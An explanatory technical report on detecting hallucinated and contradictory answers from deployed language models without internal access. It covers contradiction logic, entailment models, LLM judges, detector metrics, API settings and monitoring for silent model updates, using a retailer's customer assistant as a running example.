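# Detecting Inconsistent and Hallucinated Answers from Deployed Language Models Without Access to the Model

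## What detection from outside looks for, and what a contradiction proves

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each one according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. This procedure doesn't check the result against the facts, so a model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. These false sentences are usually called hallucinations. Hallucination detection means trying to find them automatically, preferably before anyone acts on them.

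Most organisations that need such detection did not build the model they use. Suppose a retailer runs its customer assistant on a rented model. The retailer's software sends each question to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface) and gets text back. The assistant gives 10,000 answers a day about deliveries, returns, guarantees and products, and 3% of them, or 300, are hallucinated. A real retailer would not know that rate. It would have a log of questions and answers, but no access to the internal states of the target model (the deployed model whose answers it wants to check) and no trusted database with the right answer to every question. An outside auditor would see at best the same log, and a customer would see one conversation. Non-intrusive detection means checking answers from this position, without changing the deployed system or reading its weights,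 internal states or code.

At this volume, there are too many answers to read by hand. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), of the American health company CVS Health, doubt that even reviewing a random sample is enough when the stakes are high. The retailer's numbers support this doubt, since a reviewer who reads 200 random answers a day will see about six hallucinated ones, while the other 294 go out unreviewed. Bouchard and Chauhan want each answer scored instead, so that people can spend their time on the suspicious ones.

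Better models have not eliminated the problem. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model may decline to answer any question. On the version in use in autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

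Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calculates these percentages by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that were not correct, whether wrong, partial or declined. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, and it answered about 4.6% of all the questions wrongly. The test also measures recall of facts, whereas the retailer's assistant receives the returns policy along with the question, so the figures do not predict the retailer's 3%. They do show that another model, one of the strongest of late 2026, gives a wrong answer more often than not when it fails to produce the right one.

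### Four places where statements can clash

Researchers define hallucination in slightly different ways, which matters when someone has to label answers. Bouchard and Chauhan count any content that is not factual. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, include fluent text that external evidence does not support, and Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, add text that is logically contradictory. For a deployment like the retailer's, the useful definition is an answer, or part of one, that is false or unsupported by the material supplied to the model.

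The second half of that definition covers sentences that may be true. Alansari and Luqman call a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the source and extrinsic when it adds something the source does not contain. Their extrinsic example is an answer that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds a date for the finished manuscript. The date may well be right, but it has no basis in the source. If the assistant promises free return postage and the returns page doesn't mention postage, the retailer will want to know about the promise even if postage is currently free.

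Detection from outside looks for inconsistencies, meaning pairs of statements that cannot both be true of the same case at the same time, because falsity is not visible in the text itself. Both the case and the time matter. A return limit of 30 days for one customer is compatible with a limit of 60 days for another if the second customer belongs to the loyalty scheme, and two different prices are compatible if they were given a week apart.

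A detector can look for contradictions within a single answer, as when the assistant says a kettle holds 1.7 litres and, two sentences later, recommends it for boiling two litres at once. Statements can also conflict between turns of a conversation, as when the assistant says sale items are returnable in its first reply and not returnable in its fourth. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a technique for exposing such conflicts that is inspired by cross-examination in court. Answers to the same question can also contradict each other, whether two customers happened to ask it or someone asked it twice on purpose. Finally, an answer can contradict the documents supplied with it, for example by giving a return limit of 60 days when the limit on the returns page is 30.

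Published categories match these only roughly. Alansari and Luqman use "context inconsistency" for an answer that departs from a supplied text, and "logical inconsistency" for a model's reasoning that contradicts itself. In one of their examples of context inconsistency, a passage names Leonardo da Vinci as the painter of the *Mona Lisa*, and the answer dates the painting to the 17th century. A program that only compared texts would miss this error, because the two statements clash only for someone who knows that Leonardo died in 1519. It would also miss the error in their example of logical inconsistency, which is the answer "50" to the sum 5+5x5. The correct answer is 30, but the example contains no other statement that "50" contradicts.

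### What follows from disagreement, and from agreement

If two answers about the same case contradict each other, at least one of them is false. Someone with only a log can prove this without knowing the right answer, which makes contradictions useful. But a contradiction doesn't show which answer is false. Suppose a blender's guarantee is two years in one answer and three years in another. Either could be right, but if the guarantee is really for one year, both are wrong. One of the answers must be true only if together they cover every possibility, as "it has a guarantee" and "it has no guarantee" do.

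The same reasoning extends to larger groups. Suppose that, of ten answers to one question about returns, seven give a limit of 30 days and three give 14. At most one of these limits is right, so at least three answers are false. Seven are false if the true limit is 14 days, and all ten are false if it is 21. Choosing 30 days because most answers give it assumes that the target model is right more often than wrong on this question. That assumption may be reasonable, but the contradiction is not evidence for it.

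When an answer contradicts a supplied document, however, the retailer treats the answer as wrong, because it has decided beforehand to trust the document. That judgment is mistaken if the returns page is out of date and the assistant got the new limit from somewhere else.

Agreement between answers doesn't prove that either is true. Suppose two customers ask how long they have to return a coat, and both are told 60 days. If the limit changed from 60 days to 30 last spring, both answers are false. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) notes that many factual hallucinations produce no contradiction within the output, and that repeated sampling can miss a hallucination that appears in every sample (a self-consistent error).

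People still rely on agreement because they assume that factual knowledge stays stable from one generation to the next while hallucinated content varies, as *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) states. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why that might hold. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data mentioned Messi many times puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and each new draw may produce a different one. When the probability is spread out like this, a false answer tends to change when someone asks again. The coat example is different, because a model can learn an outdated fact just as firmly as a current one.

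So agreement is evidence, and its strength depends on how often false answers are repeated. Suppose the retailer asks the assistant every question twice, and the second answer agrees with the first for 95% of the sound answers and 40% of the hallucinated ones (both percentages are made up). Then 9,215 sound answers and 120 hallucinated ones pass. An answer that passes has about a 1.3% chance of being hallucinated, down from 3% before the check. This is a real improvement, but 120 hallucinated answers a day still reach customers, each supported by a matching second answer.

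### Access, and two meanings of "no extra resources"

A checker's access to the target model limits which methods it can use. Black-box access provides only text, grey-box access adds token probabilities, and white-box access also exposes the internal states, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. White-box methods perform strongly according to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), but commercial APIs do not offer the access they need. Grey-box methods take only simple arithmetic on a single answer, though Bouchard and Chauhan point out that many APIs do not return token probabilities either. The terms vary between papers. Manakul and colleagues call a method that uses token probabilities grey-box, while Bouchard and Chauhan call it white-box, so anyone comparing papers has to check what each method takes as input.

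With black-box access, the retailer still has to choose between checking the answers already in its log and asking for new ones. A passive check uses only text the deployment has already produced. An active check puts further questions to the target model, or puts the customer's question to another model, and compares the answers. For example, comparing Monday's and Tuesday's answers about the coat is a passive check, while asking about the coat five more times to see whether the limit changes is an active one. An active check can produce a comparison for a question nobody has asked before, but a passive search across the log has to wait for a second answer about the same case.

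A passive check can still use extra resources, and the common label "zero-resource" causes confusion about this. In the strict sense, the label means that the check makes no further model calls and uses no other model. In the loose sense, it means only that the check consults no external source of knowledge. Most published methods called "zero-resource" meet only the loose sense. Manakul and colleagues define the term as using no external database. Their method, SelfCheckGPT, draws 20 further answers to the same question and compares each sentence of the original with each of the 20. One variant prompts a language model for every comparison. Their test passages average eight sentences, so this variant needs an average of 160 comparison prompts per passage. On the retailer's traffic, the redrawing alone would require 200,000 extra answers a day.

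Bouchard and Chauhan use "zero-resource" in the same way, applying it to repeated sampling and to methods that ask a second language model for a verdict. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) needs only one answer and no token probabilities. But it uses another model, Llama-3, to turn the answer into a sequence of numerical vectors, and it relies on predictors fitted beforehand to hallucinated and non-hallucinated responses. Where the API returns token probabilities, arithmetic on them would be zero-resource in the strict sense. With text alone, little qualifies except fixed rules, such as a script that extracts every return period in the log and lists the products that have two different ones.

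### Entailment models, judges and the measures of a detector

A script like that fails as soon as the wording varies, so most detectors use a model to compare the texts. An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Given "Sale items can go back within 14 days" and "You have a month to return anything in the sale", it should classify the pair as a contradiction. The order matters because a long statement can support a short one without the reverse being true. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore run the classifier in both directions and average the two contradiction probabilities.

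Small choices in the scoring can have odd effects. Manakul and colleagues leave out the neutral class and compute

P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)),

where z_c and z_e are the classifier's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. Suppose the raw scores for a pair of sentences are 5 for neutral, −1 for contradiction and −2 for entailment. With all three classes included, more than 99% of the probability is on neutral. The formula returns 0.73. Two sentences that have nothing to do with each other can thus look like a probable contradiction. The proof in the previous pages was about statements, and a detector has only a classifier's reading of them.

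An LLM judge is a language model prompted to assess another model's answer. The "blind judge" in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) receives the question and the answer but no reference material. Its prompt lists five warning signs, including suspiciously specific details, contradiction of widely known facts and inconsistency within the answer, and requires a probability of hallucination, a confidence score and an explanation. The judge has no database to check against, so whether it recognises a contradiction of widely known facts depends on what it learned in training. Relying on that training is permissible under a loose reading of "no extra resources". Assessing logged answers is a passive check unless the retailer uses the target model itself as the judge.

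Entailment models and judges both produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. Bouchard and Chauhan score confidence, so they flag low scores. To measure how well the flags work, someone has to determine which answers were hallucinated and count how often the flags match. The table continues the example in which the retailer asks every question twice and flags an answer when the second one disagrees.

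| | Hallucinated | Sound | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 485 | 665 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 9,215 | 9,335 |
| All | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of hallucinated answers that the check flags: 180 of 300, or 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound answers that it flags, 485 of 9,700, or 5%. The check can flag a sound answer because the second answer was the false one, or because the comparison went wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, here 180 of 665, or about 27%. It is low mainly because only 3% of all answers are hallucinated, a share called the base rate.

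All three measures change when the retailer moves the threshold, and precision also changes with the base rate. Researchers often prefer a number that depends on neither, usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated answer above a random sound one. If two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the hallucinated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The retailer cannot tell from a high AUROC how many of its flags would be false alarms.

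Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), where the score for guessing depends on the data. In the sentences on which Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT, 73% were not factual, so guessing would score about 0.73. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* lists SelfCheckGPT with an AUC-PR of 0.93 next to semantic entropy, another method based on repeated sampling, with an AUROC of 0.79. Because these are different metrics, the gap between the two figures doesn't show which method is better.

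## What the deployment must allow and keep stable

Asking every question twice works as a check only if the target model generates the second answer from scratch, under the same name and settings, for a customer in the same position. Other detectors need token probabilities or permission to read the log. The retailer should test these conditions before choosing a detector, because most of them, when unmet, cause no error message, and the software keeps producing meaningless scores.

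### Records, changed facts and different customers

To compare two answers, the retailer needs to know when the assistant gave them, which customer details affected them and which documents the software attached. It also needs the system prompt, the standing instructions that its software sends with every question. To ask a question again, it needs the complete request, including earlier turns of the conversation. A simple test is to pick 20 answers from last month and try to rebuild the exact request behind each. If an engineer can't do that, the repeated request is effectively a different question, and a different answer isn't evidence that the assistant is inconsistent.

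The log should also contain the model name that the API returns with each answer. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same fairness test on commercial models in September 2025 and September 2026, but the software did not store the returned names the first time. Billing records later helped to identify three of the four models. For the fourth, OpenAI's usage history no longer covered the first test, and only the old program code showed which model Facchini had requested.

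Even a complete log can lead to false reports of contradiction, because facts can change between two answers. If the refund period falls from 30 days to 14 on 1 March, an answer of 30 days in February and an answer of 14 days in March are both right. If 50 customers asked in the week before the change and 50 in the week after, a program that compares every pair will report 2,500 false contradictions. Logging the version of the returns page that the assistant received, and comparing only answers that share a version, prevents this. Prices and stock change constantly, so for those the program has to compare only answers given within a short time of each other.

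The correct answer may also differ between two customers on the same day, as with the 60-day limit for members of the loyalty scheme. It can depend on the order date too, since orders from February may keep the old refund period after the rules change. To see how much this affects a detector, someone can take 50 reported contradictions and list the customer details that differ within each pair. If membership or order date differs in most of them, the detector has to compare answers only among customers under the same refund rules.

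Ignoring these details also hides errors. If the assistant wrongly tells a non-member that the limit is 60 days, the answer looks well supported because it matches hundreds of correct answers to members.

### Fresh answers that can vary

A semantic cache stores earlier answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough, which saves a call to the model. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) found in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* that a cache with a fixed similarity threshold of 0.97 answered 66% of a stream of chat prompts and 23% of a stream of web searches from its store.

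A cache repeats stored answers, so their agreement is not evidence that the model answers consistently. If 40 customers ask about the coat and the cache answers 38 of them, the log contains 40 matching answers, but the model generated only two. The cache can also return the answer to a different question. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a test on 10,000 synthetic prompts without repetitions, in which every stored answer that the existing tool GPTCache returned was wrong. The test was extreme, since no stored answer could have been right, but it shows that a contradiction between a cached answer and a new one may come from the cache rather than the model. The log should therefore record which of the two each answer came from.

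The retailer can ask its engineers whether a cache exists, then check their reply by sending the same request ten times. The request should have many acceptable answers, such as a request for a two-sentence greeting. Identical greetings suggest a cache if they arrive unusually fast, or settings that suppress variation if they arrive at normal speed.

The main such setting is temperature. The model gives each possible next token i a raw score z_i, and the temperature T controls how these scores become probabilities:

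P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the only possible answers are "30" and "14", with raw scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, "30" has a probability of 73%, and five sampled answers will include both numbers about 79% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, with the same raw scores, its probability is 99.3%, and five sampled answers will include both only about 3% of the time. A method that measures disagreement between repeated answers would therefore almost always miss the uncertainty at 0.2.

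Several current APIs no longer let the customer choose the temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page says it must be 1.0 or left unset, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer reports that GPT-5 nano rejected 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. Answers from these models can vary, but the retailer can't adjust how much. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also warns of a case in which the gateway accepts the setting but ignores it. The retailer can use the ten greetings to check what the setting actually does.

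If the customer can choose the settings, the check should use the same ones as the live assistant. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Matters*, point out that one model may answer the same question differently under different settings, which makes it hard to tell whether the deployment itself has changed.

### Token probabilities, permission and cost

A single request can show whether an API returns token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. They could reach 710 endpoints, each being one model served by one provider, and 164 of them (23%) returned probabilities. Those 164 listed only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. According to an error message in another OpenAI forum thread (*GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*), reasoning models, which generate working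 before they answer, do not support token probabilities, though a user there did get some from GPT-5.1.

Without this output, the retailer can use grey-box methods only if the target model's weights are public. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run a logged answer through the model once and get a probability for every token. *User-side Model Consistency Monitoring for Open Source Large Language Models Inference Services* (Miao and Fang, 2025) does this to check whether a provider is secretly serving a smaller or less precise model than the one it advertises.

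The retailer's lawyers need to establish, with reference to its contracts, whether staff may read customers' conversations for quality control, how long the log may be kept and whether another company may receive it. If the retailer deletes conversations after a week, a passive check can't compare this month's answers with last month's. Sending logged answers to an outside judge creates another copy, which the provider may keep. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2. Removing names and order numbers from the log protects customers, but removing membership status as well would bring back the false contradictions between answers to members and answers to non-members.

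The provider's terms may also restrict testing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that the terms of six restrict benchmarking, or could plausibly do so through clauses about competing products.

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a request from the retailer contains 1,000 tokens and the answer 200, each answer costs 1.6 cents. Generating five extra answers to every question would cost $800 a day, and generating the 20 that SelfCheckGPT draws would cost $3,200. The model's thinking tokens would add to this. Anthropic's prompt cache could cut the input cost to a fortieth, and the repeated answers could still differ because the cache stores the processed request, not the answer. Even if all the extra calls run at once, a customer who must wait for the check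 is delayed by at least one more round of generation.

### Why an API changes without notice

The customer writes a model name into its software, and the provider decides which system handles requests for that name. Some names are aliases that providers redirect on purpose. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol, and Abraham and Bucknall followed the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Providers can also replace the system behind a name with a version number. According to Facchini, Google's changelog announced on 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

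A fixed version is safer, but the provider can still change the software around it. According to OpenAI's documentation, cited by Facchini, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and this can alter the output of the same model. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. None of the contracts Facchini examined, from five model developers and one hosting company, guarantees a stable model. Notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, the provider gave three months' notice instead of the promised six.

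Other changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests and went unnoticed for weeks.

Answers can vary even when nobody has changed anything. Providers process requests in batches, and batch sizes depend on how busy the servers are. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) explains that changes in batch size can affect the calculation enough to alter the output even at a temperature of 0. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

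Facchini's study gives some evidence that a model's behavior can change while its dated name stays the same. The study sent the same 5,400 requests to one GPT-4.1 snapshot in both years, asking how much to invest in a startup whose founder's name and university varied. Taken together, the nine measured effects of those details differed between the years (p = 0.005). For example, an advantage of 0.30 standard deviations for French names disappeared. No single effect passed the study's strictest test, so the evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any one effect.

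*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports drift in a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic promises not to update, and concludes that pinning a model's weights does not pin its behavior. One part of the measured bias halved while another stayed exactly the same, so an average over many questions could have hidden the change.

### How outside monitors detect a change

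Leshin and colleagues built Stability Monitor, which needs only text. It takes a "fingerprint" of an endpoint by sending 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts, with several requests per prompt, and converting each response into a numerical vector. For each prompt, it then compares the old responses X with the new responses Y by their energy distance:

2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

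The energy distance is twice the average distance between an old and a new response, minus the average distance between two old responses and the average distance between two new ones. If all three averages are 1, the energy distance is 0 and the two sets look alike. If the average distance between old and new responses rises to 1.5 and the other two averages stay at 1, the energy distance is 1. The program adds up the energy distances for all prompts.

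Some distance between old and new responses arises by chance, so the monitor runs a permutation test. It repeatedly pools the old and new responses to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the total distance. The p-value is the share of random splits whose total is at least as large as the real one. Every few hours the monitor compares a new fingerprint with the same baseline. If it raised an alarm at every p-value below 0.05, about one comparison in 20 would set off an alarm even on an endpoint that never changed. It therefore adds each result to the evidence so far and records a change only when the accumulated evidence passes a limit. The newest fingerprint then becomes the baseline.

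The team tested the monitor on a model they hosted themselves. It detected, at the next hourly fingerprint, switches to a different model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025, the team monitored Kimi K2 on several companies' endpoints. Almost every fingerprint of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. A month later, another host, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed.

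Log-probability tracking, the method of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, is far cheaper where an API returns token probabilities. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate too, so the method repeats the request and averages the values for each token. Its test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages, and a permutation test again estimates how large a difference chance would produce.

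To measure sensitivity, the team made 290 altered versions of five open models by training them further, removing weights or adding noise. Log-probability tracking separated altered models from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the clearer advantage of log-probability tracking is that hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year instead of $332. The team then followed 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. They asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed one, so the number of false alarms among the 37 is unknown.

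B3IT, a later method from much the same group, does not need token probabilities. At the lowest temperature, it searches for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost tied, because a small change in the model will then make one of them stop appearing. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a model replacement in a host's public changelog. But the method's sensitivity depends on temperatures near 0, which the newer APIs described above do not accept. For those models, fingerprints of ordinary text are more practical.

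These monitors can show that an endpoint has changed, but not whether its answers about returns have become worse. To check that, the retailer needs a fixed set of its own questions. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of these questions where the type of outcome changes after an update, for instance from answering the customer to passing them to a colleague. A change from "30 days" to "14 days" does not affect this share, because both are answers, so someone also has to check the content.

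The retailer should run its questions twice on the same day before it interprets any difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the same model version gave conflicting answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

### Why a changed endpoint invalidates an old threshold

The retailer chooses a threshold from the scores of one endpoint's answers. Suppose it asks every question five more times and flags an answer when at least two repeats disagree with it. At first this flags 5% of the sound answers, or 485 a day. After an update, the model's wording varies more, so the entailment model misclassifies more pairs of answers, and the same rule flags 12% of the sound answers, or 1,164 a day.

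An update can also make the model repeat its errors more consistently. The detector then misses more hallucinations and raises fewer flags, and the retailer can't distinguish this from a real improvement by the number of flags alone.

The share of hallucinated answers may also change. *HalluScan* (2026) tested thresholds from one subject area on another. Scientific questions had a hallucination rate of 93% and produced aggressive thresholds. Common-sense questions had a rate of only 2.5%, and thresholds from such high-rate areas scored 0.06 on them in F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The exact figure is unreliable because the common-sense set contained only five hallucinations, but one would expect a low score when nearly every answer is sound.

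Cui and colleagues observed a related failure in a cache. They set a similarity threshold on the first 10% of a stream of questions and kept it while the topics changed. By the end, the cache had returned wrong answers at more than 11 times the permitted rate.

If the detector includes an LLM judge, the judge's endpoint needs monitoring too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a GPT-4o evaluator with a dated model name strongly influenced another system's preferences in May 2026 but had no measurable effect in June under the same procedure. This is one case with eight runs a month, and the silent update offered as an explanation is an inference. Whatever the cause, the retailer's scores from May and June would not be on the same scale, and it would need newly labelled answers to set the threshold again.

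### Which checks each deployment permits

| Position | Checks on existing answers | Checks that need new answers | Monitoring for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window only | Contradictions within one's own conversations; a separate judge for single answers | Repeating or rewording a question by hand; asking another model | A few fixed questions, repeated by hand |
| API without token probabilities | The same, run automatically on one's own requests | Automatic repetition and rewording; a second model | Text fingerprints; B3IT if the API accepts a low temperature |
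| API with token probabilities | The same, plus arithmetic on any probabilities saved with the answers | The same, with probabilities for each new answer | Log-probability tracking |
| Operator with full logs | Contradictions across customers and dates, within the same policy version and customer group | Whatever the API permits, with the original request rebuilt from the log | Whatever the API permits, plus the returned model name and trends in live answers |

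Someone with only a chat window has the least control over what they are comparing. Abraham and Bucknall's sample includes seven companies that offer both an API and a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated model version the chatbot uses. Two answers from different days may therefore come from different models. Memory or earlier turns may also affect the second answer unless the user starts a new conversation with memory switched off.

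The last row and one of the two API rows both apply to the retailer. If its model is Claude Fable 5.2, it can search its whole log for contradictions and pay for repeated answers, but it can't control how much those answers vary. If its lawyers forbid access to the log, it can still ask the assistant its own test questions, but these will miss any error that depends on what real customers ask.

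## Finding contradictions in answers already given

If its lawyers allow it to read the log, the retailer can search for contradictions in answers that customers have already received. This passive check works the same way on a single answer, a conversation or the whole log. A program splits the answers into single claims and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. It then picks pairs of claims about the same subject, tests each pair with an entailment model or an LLM judge, and combines the results into a flag.

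### Splitting and rewriting

Suppose the assistant writes: "The kettle holds 1.7 litres. It isn't in the sale, so you have 30 days to return it." The program should extract the capacity, the fact that the kettle isn't in the sale and the 30-day return limit. The word "so" also implies that sale items have a different limit, which another answer may contradict. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model to write out such implied claims. For example, the model extracts the claim that embroidery is a needlework technique from "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique". They give the model the whole reply at once because it missed more implied content when they split the text into sentences first.

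The program also needs rules about what to leave out. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) uses a prompt, written for mental health chatbots, that requires 5 to 15 factual statements per answer and excludes opinions, questions and instructions to the user. These rules wouldn't suit the retailer, because they would exclude instructions such as "Send it back within 14 days", which contains the return limit. A minimum of five would also tend to make the model pad its list of statements for short answers, since the replies that Lewis and colleagues annotated contained 3.9 claims on average.

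Rewriting replaces "it" with "the kettle" and adds any condition the claim depends on, such as a date or the customer's membership. The model usually needs the earlier turns to do this. When Lewis and colleagues withheld them in one test, their system's accuracy in telling supported replies from unsupported ones fell from 81.7% to 77.2%.

Rewriting a sentence inaccurately as a claim can create a contradiction that was never in the text. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) extracted facts from Wikipedia and used a filter to select 1,880 that might conflict with other pages. Annotators checked whether each fact matched the paragraph it came from, and 955 remained. The filter probably increased the losses, since a distorted fact is more likely to contradict something than a faithful one. But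 any contradiction detector selects claims in the same way, so reviewers need to see the original sentences as well as the rewritten claims.

### Choosing and testing pairs

A set of n claims contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. An answer with 12 claims has 66 pairs, few enough to check them all. But 1,000 logged answers make 499,500 pairs even if the program compares whole answers rather than claims, and a day's 10,000 answers make about 50 million. Most of these comparisons are useless because the two answers are about different things. If the program sorts the 1,000 answers into 50 groups of 20 that answer similar questions, and compares answers only within each group, 9,500 pairs remain.

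*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) lists two other ways to reduce the number of comparisons. The program can compare each claim only with the K claims closest to it in meaning, which for 1,000 claims and K = 10 means at most 10,000 comparisons. It can also give a judge the whole set in one prompt. This can reveal contradictions that no single pair contains, for example when the assistant says the red kettle is cheaper than the blue one, the blue one is cheaper than the white one, and the white one is cheaper than the red one.

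Models used as judges differ widely in how well they detect contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about the positions of fictional places. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15% of them and the reasoning model o4-mini in 99%. Newer models are stronger, but a retailer that chooses a small judge to save money should run a test like this first.

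*LegalWiz* (2025) combines a cheap test with an expensive one. An entailment model reads each selected pair from a legal document and passes it to an LLM if it finds a contradiction or if its confidence is 0.7 or lower. Both models give a label l (1 for a contradiction, 0 for none) and a confidence p. The combined score is

s = (p_E · l_E + p_L · l_L) / (p_E + p_L),

where E stands for the entailment model and L for the LLM. If the entailment model reports a contradiction with a confidence of 0.6 and the LLM disagrees with a confidence of 0.9, the score is 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the more confident model wins every disagreement. That is a questionable rule, because a classifier's probability and an LLM's stated confidence are not on the same scale. The LLM also never sees a contradiction that the entailment model has confidently dismissed.

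If the program flags an answer whenever any pair of its claims fails the test, long answers are more likely to be flagged wrongly. If the test wrongly reports 1% of harmless pairs, each independently of the others, an answer with four claims (six pairs) has a 6% chance of a false flag, while an answer with 12 claims (66 pairs) has a 48% chance. One safeguard is to make the judge cite two specific, incompatible passages for every contradiction, as *Beyond Correctness* (2026) does.

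### Within one answer

*Beyond Correctness* counts two passages in an answer as contradictory only if they concern the same case at the same time and measure in the same way. The answer must also not withdraw either passage or offer it as an alternative. In one of the paper's examples, an answer first identifies an artifact as a bronze *zun* and ends by calling it a bronze *ding* (two types of ancient Chinese vessel).

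Such contradictions are surprisingly hard for LLM judges to detect. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) found that models were generally better at detecting contradictions between two documents than within one.

The most detailed recent evidence on long texts comes from fiction. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that extracts passages likely to conflict, compares them in pairs and records the quotations behind each verdict. The test used 200 stories that a language model had written to contain 1,000 deliberate contradictions. The checker found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional novelists who read the same stories found only 17% of the contradictions, so a human reviewer's failure to find a problem in a long text is weak evidence that there is none.

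The 88% comes from stories with five planted errors each, and ordinary text contains far fewer. In stories of about 9,000 words, the checker reported an average of 0.09 errors per story for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's rate is 0.11 errors per 10,000 words. At that rate, if the retailer's assistant wrote 150 words per answer, the checker would report about 17 contradictions a day, compared with 300 hallucinated answers. This estimate may be too high, because contradictory statements in these stories were often a quarter of the story apart, and in a short answer the model has less earlier text to stay consistent with.

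When contradictions are this rare, the judge must be able to report none. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt that requires a model to pick at least one inconsistent sentence from a list of suspicious ones. That is reasonable for a document known to contain a contradiction, but on the retailer's log it would cause a false alarm for every sound answer that reached this step.

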